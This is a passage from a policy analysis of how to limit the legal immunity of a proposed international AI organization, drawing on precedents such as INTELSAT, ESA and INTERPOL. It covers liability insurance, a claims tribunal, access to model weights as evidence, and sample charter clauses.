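A New Jersey software company sued the European Space Agency in a US court, alleging that the agency had passed its licensed programs to outsiders without paying. The trial judge treated the agency's duty to waive immunity as if it were a waiver. On appeal, Sloviter (2010), in *Oss Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency*, observed that the treaty makes the agency's council responsible for waiving immunity, but let the case proceed because the licences were commercial activity. The agency had also signed contracts accepting the jurisdiction of New Jersey's courts, which it later called a mistake.

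A duty to waive immunity is useful only if someone other than the organization can enforce it. The charter could let a claimant ask an independent tribunal for the waiver, or provide that immunity ends unless the council gives a reasoned refusal within 60 days.

An exception to immunity doesn't help a victim if the organization can't or won't pay. The vehicle exceptions work well partly because most countries require motor insurance. An AI charter needs its own insurance requirement and a right for victims to sue the insurer directly, since the insurer has no immunity. However, policies have limits and exclusions, and a model that disabled a thousand hospitals could easily cause more damage than any insurer would cover.

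Member states can promise to pay what the organization doesn't, a guarantee the tin council's creditors lacked. The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, which the European Space Agency has accepted, makes an organization's members liable if the organization hasn't paid an agreed or awarded sum within six months. But only states can claim under it, so an AI charter would have to extend the guarantee to private claimants.

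### Keeping title in national hands

A state can keep ownership of its chips, and a developer can keep ownership of its weights, by giving the organization only a right to use them under a loan or licence agreement.

Similarly, under their 1998 agreement, the partners in the International Space Station own the modules they supply, and each keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers. They never created an international organization to run the station, so the agreement doesn't show how a national owner would fare in a dispute with an immune operator.

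Retained title protects claims best when the owner is a private company, since a US court can order the company to end the licence. The licence should end automatically on such an order and require the organization to delete its copies, including any new versions it has trained from them.

Government ownership helps outsiders less, because a government has its own immunity. If the US government owned the weights, the novelist could seek compensation from it under a federal statute, but she couldn't get a deletion order under that statute.

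The biggest risk is that an owner can't enforce its title once the assets are in an inviolable building. A clause protecting archives "held by" the organization could cover a licensed model, and marshals are not allowed to enter the building to recover it. The host-state agreement therefore has to exclude lent assets from inviolability and give the owner a right of access.

### A claims tribunal that can see the evidence

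A standing tribunal is usually the easiest limit to get other members to accept, because it keeps disputes out of any one member's courts. Founders control the tribunal's independence through the charter, and they should settle who appoints its judges before there are defendants they might want to protect.

INTERPOL provides a partial precedent. In the early 1980s France, its host state, refused to give it wider immunities unless it accepted a supervisory board to check the accuracy of the personal information in its files. The Justice Department thought the board might ease fears that INTERPOL could share information about people "outside the reach of any nation's laws". The board later became the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files. The Commission has access to INTERPOL's data and, since 2017, has made binding decisions on requests to correct or delete it, which gives a remedy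 to people with no other way to see or challenge their files.

An AI tribunal would need the power to award compensation, because a correction would not cover a dairy's loss from spoiled milk. It would also need access to the usage logs, the training data and sometimes the weights. The definition of "archives" could block that access and make the tribunal ineffective. INTELSAT's 1978 protocol defined the word to include "optical and magnetic recordings belonging to or held by INTELSAT". Drafters who copied that definition would probably make every file in the data centre inviolable.

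The Irish Statute Book also reprints the protocol's duty to cooperate with national authorities "at all times" so that they can administer justice. Compliance is voluntary in practice unless a judge can enforce that duty. An AI charter should list the records that the tribunal may see and allow the tribunal to presume that any record the organization withholds would count against it.

### The security case against opening the weights

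The argument for keeping model weights out of court is strong. A stolen contract can embarrass its owner, but anyone who steals a powerful model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and copy it for others. Courts aren't equipped to protect such a file. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary announced extra protection for sensitive documents after sophisticated cyberattacks on its case system. Giving courts, lawyers and experts in twelve member states access to the weights would multiply the chances of a leak.

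The argument is a much weaker reason to keep all evidence secret. An expert can test a model on the organization's own machines and leave with only the answers. Logs raise a different concern, users' privacy, but a judge can order a sample with names removed, as happened with the 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

Testing on the defendant's machines has its own risks. In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times and other publishers wrote to the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the publishers' work searching OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided. The lawyers said they had no reason to think it was deliberate. An AI tribunal should have its own staff run the test machines, inside the data centre and disconnected from the internet.

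Judges should be able to order tests of the weights, but never a copy. They should also be able to order the weights deleted, because deletion doesn't require anyone to take the file anywhere.

### Revoking the designation or passing a new law

If states grant too much immunity at the start, the United States can reduce it later. One way is for the President to revoke the organization's designation, but that leaves any treaty immunity in place.

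Congress can do more, because US judges will follow a later statute that clearly overrides a treaty. But France's constitution ranks ratified treaties above ordinary statutes, so a French law passed after the dentist's accident probably couldn't remove an immunity that the host-state agreement had already given.

The ORBIT Act shows how Congress words such a change. The Act, codified in the U.S. Code, provided that "notwithstanding any other law or executive agreement", COMSAT would have no immunity as an INTELSAT signatory. The wording suited INTELSAT because presidents had joined it through executive agreements, without Senate approval of a treaty. Because the provision removed COMSAT's immunity but not INTELSAT's, it only indirectly supports a statute that would remove an organization's own immunity. If the Senate had approved an AI body's charter, a law removing that body's immunity should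 mention treaties by name.

Congress also softened the change in ways a negotiator could copy. COMSAT kept its old protection for anything it did before 17 March 2000. It also remained protected when it carried out a specific written instruction from the US government. If it was liable for its actions as a signatory, it had to pay only a share of the judgment equal to its share of INTELSAT. The same terms would suit a national laboratory that votes or runs tests on a government's behalf at an AI body.

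The court in *Weidner* judged immunity as of the filing date. Its reasoning suggests that, after a revocation, someone harmed while the organization was immune could sue, provided the deadline for suing hadn't passed. The organization would object that it had relied on its immunity. A charter should address this directly, perhaps by giving members six months' notice of any change, the period INTELSAT's protocol required before a state could leave it.

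### How far one member could steer the body

Every instrument described here restores to members' courts some of the power over the organization that immunity takes away. Members may also want different limits. INTELSAT's protocol let states make reservations to any of its provisions. If 12 members each made their own reservations to an AI charter, the organization could face 12 sets of rules, and lawyers would bring their cases where its immunity was weakest.

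The ORBIT Act shows that one member can put pressure on an international body even when the body is immune from suit. Congress used it to give INTELSAT, which had more than a hundred member countries, about a year to privatize. The United States used licences and orbital positions as leverage, and INTELSAT's immunity was no defence against either. Competitors had also been pressing for change since the early 1980s, and the members themselves amended INTELSAT's founding agreement in November 2000. A host state that controls an AI body's electricity and chip imports has similar power, whether or not suppliers can sue the body over unpaid bills.

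The objection is still persuasive against some court orders. A judge in Virginia who halted a training run would overrule 11 other governments, and an elected state attorney general might be eager to seek such an order. Awarding $3 million to a dairy would not change anyone's policy. Negotiators can therefore let national courts award compensation but leave orders about how to train or test a model to the tribunal. They can also bar punitive damages, which a hostile jury could set very high. They can put these limits in the charter and allow no reservations, so that every member accepts the same ones.

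### Sample clauses for the example organization

These clauses assume that the example organization has not yet opened. The sums and time limits are illustrative.

1. Any person may sue the Organization for compensation, but not punitive damages, in the courts of a member state where it sold the service, ran the computer system or caused the damage. The claimant does not need a contract.
2. The Organization accepts every transferred asset subject to lawsuits already pending against the former owner. It will carry out a final order to delete or return the asset at all its sites.
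3. Lenders keep title to their chips and weights. A lender may recall them on 180 days' notice, or immediately if a court orders it to.
4. "Archives" means the council's papers and its correspondence with members. It excludes model weights, code, training data and usage logs. A court or the Tribunal may order an expert to examine these inside the data centre, under seal, but may not order a copy of the weights.
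5. A Tribunal of nine judges, none of them chosen by the Organization, will hear any claim that a national court cannot. Apart from orders under clause 2, only the Tribunal may order the Organization to change, withdraw or stop training a model.
6. The Organization will carry $1 billion of insurance for damage to outsiders, who may sue the insurer directly. If a final judgment or award remains unpaid after six months, the members will pay it in proportion to their contributions.
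7. A host state's safety inspectors may enter a data centre on 24 hours' notice. If a host state requires approval for a training run, the Organization needs that approval at every site. The Tribunal will review a refusal within 30 days.
8. A creditor with a final judgment may collect from customers' fees and from any account that receives them, but may not seize weights or chips.
9. No host-state agreement or national law may give the Organization more immunity than this charter. Members will pass any laws needed to give these clauses effect in their courts.

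Clause 7 extends ITER's approach to an AI model that can be moved between countries in half an hour. Clause 9 needs a matching US executive order. The International Organizations Immunities Act makes archives inviolable without defining them, so the President should withhold the immunities in section 2(c) as far as clauses 4 and 7 require.

| Earlier claim | What the clauses reopen | What stays closed |
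|---|---|---|
| Ohio hospital group, owed $40 million | Collection from customers' fees, then from the members (6, 8) | Seizing chips or weights |
| Novelist suing the original developer | Deletion in Virginia and France; the index of training data, under seal (2, 4) | A copy of the weights |
| Ohio dairy | A suit in Ohio or Virginia, even if staff in Geneva launched the agent (1) | An Ohio judge's order to change the agent |
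| Kenyan water company | A suit in Virginia over the flood, because the model ran there (1) | A guarantee that the US judge won't send the case to Kenya |
| Dentist in Lille | A suit in France, with an insurer behind it (1, 6) | Punitive damages |
| Customer accused of planning to hack a hospital | The rest of his conversations (4) | The council's discussion of his case |
| Safety regulator | Entry to the data centre; approval before training (7) | A stop order without the Tribunal |

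The other members would probably object most to clause 7, since it gives three host states a power the other nine lack. If the negotiator has to give up clause 7, clause 2 is the one to keep. It burdens the organization only if the organization accepts an asset that is already in dispute, and it removes a developer's main reason to transfer a model during a lawsuit.
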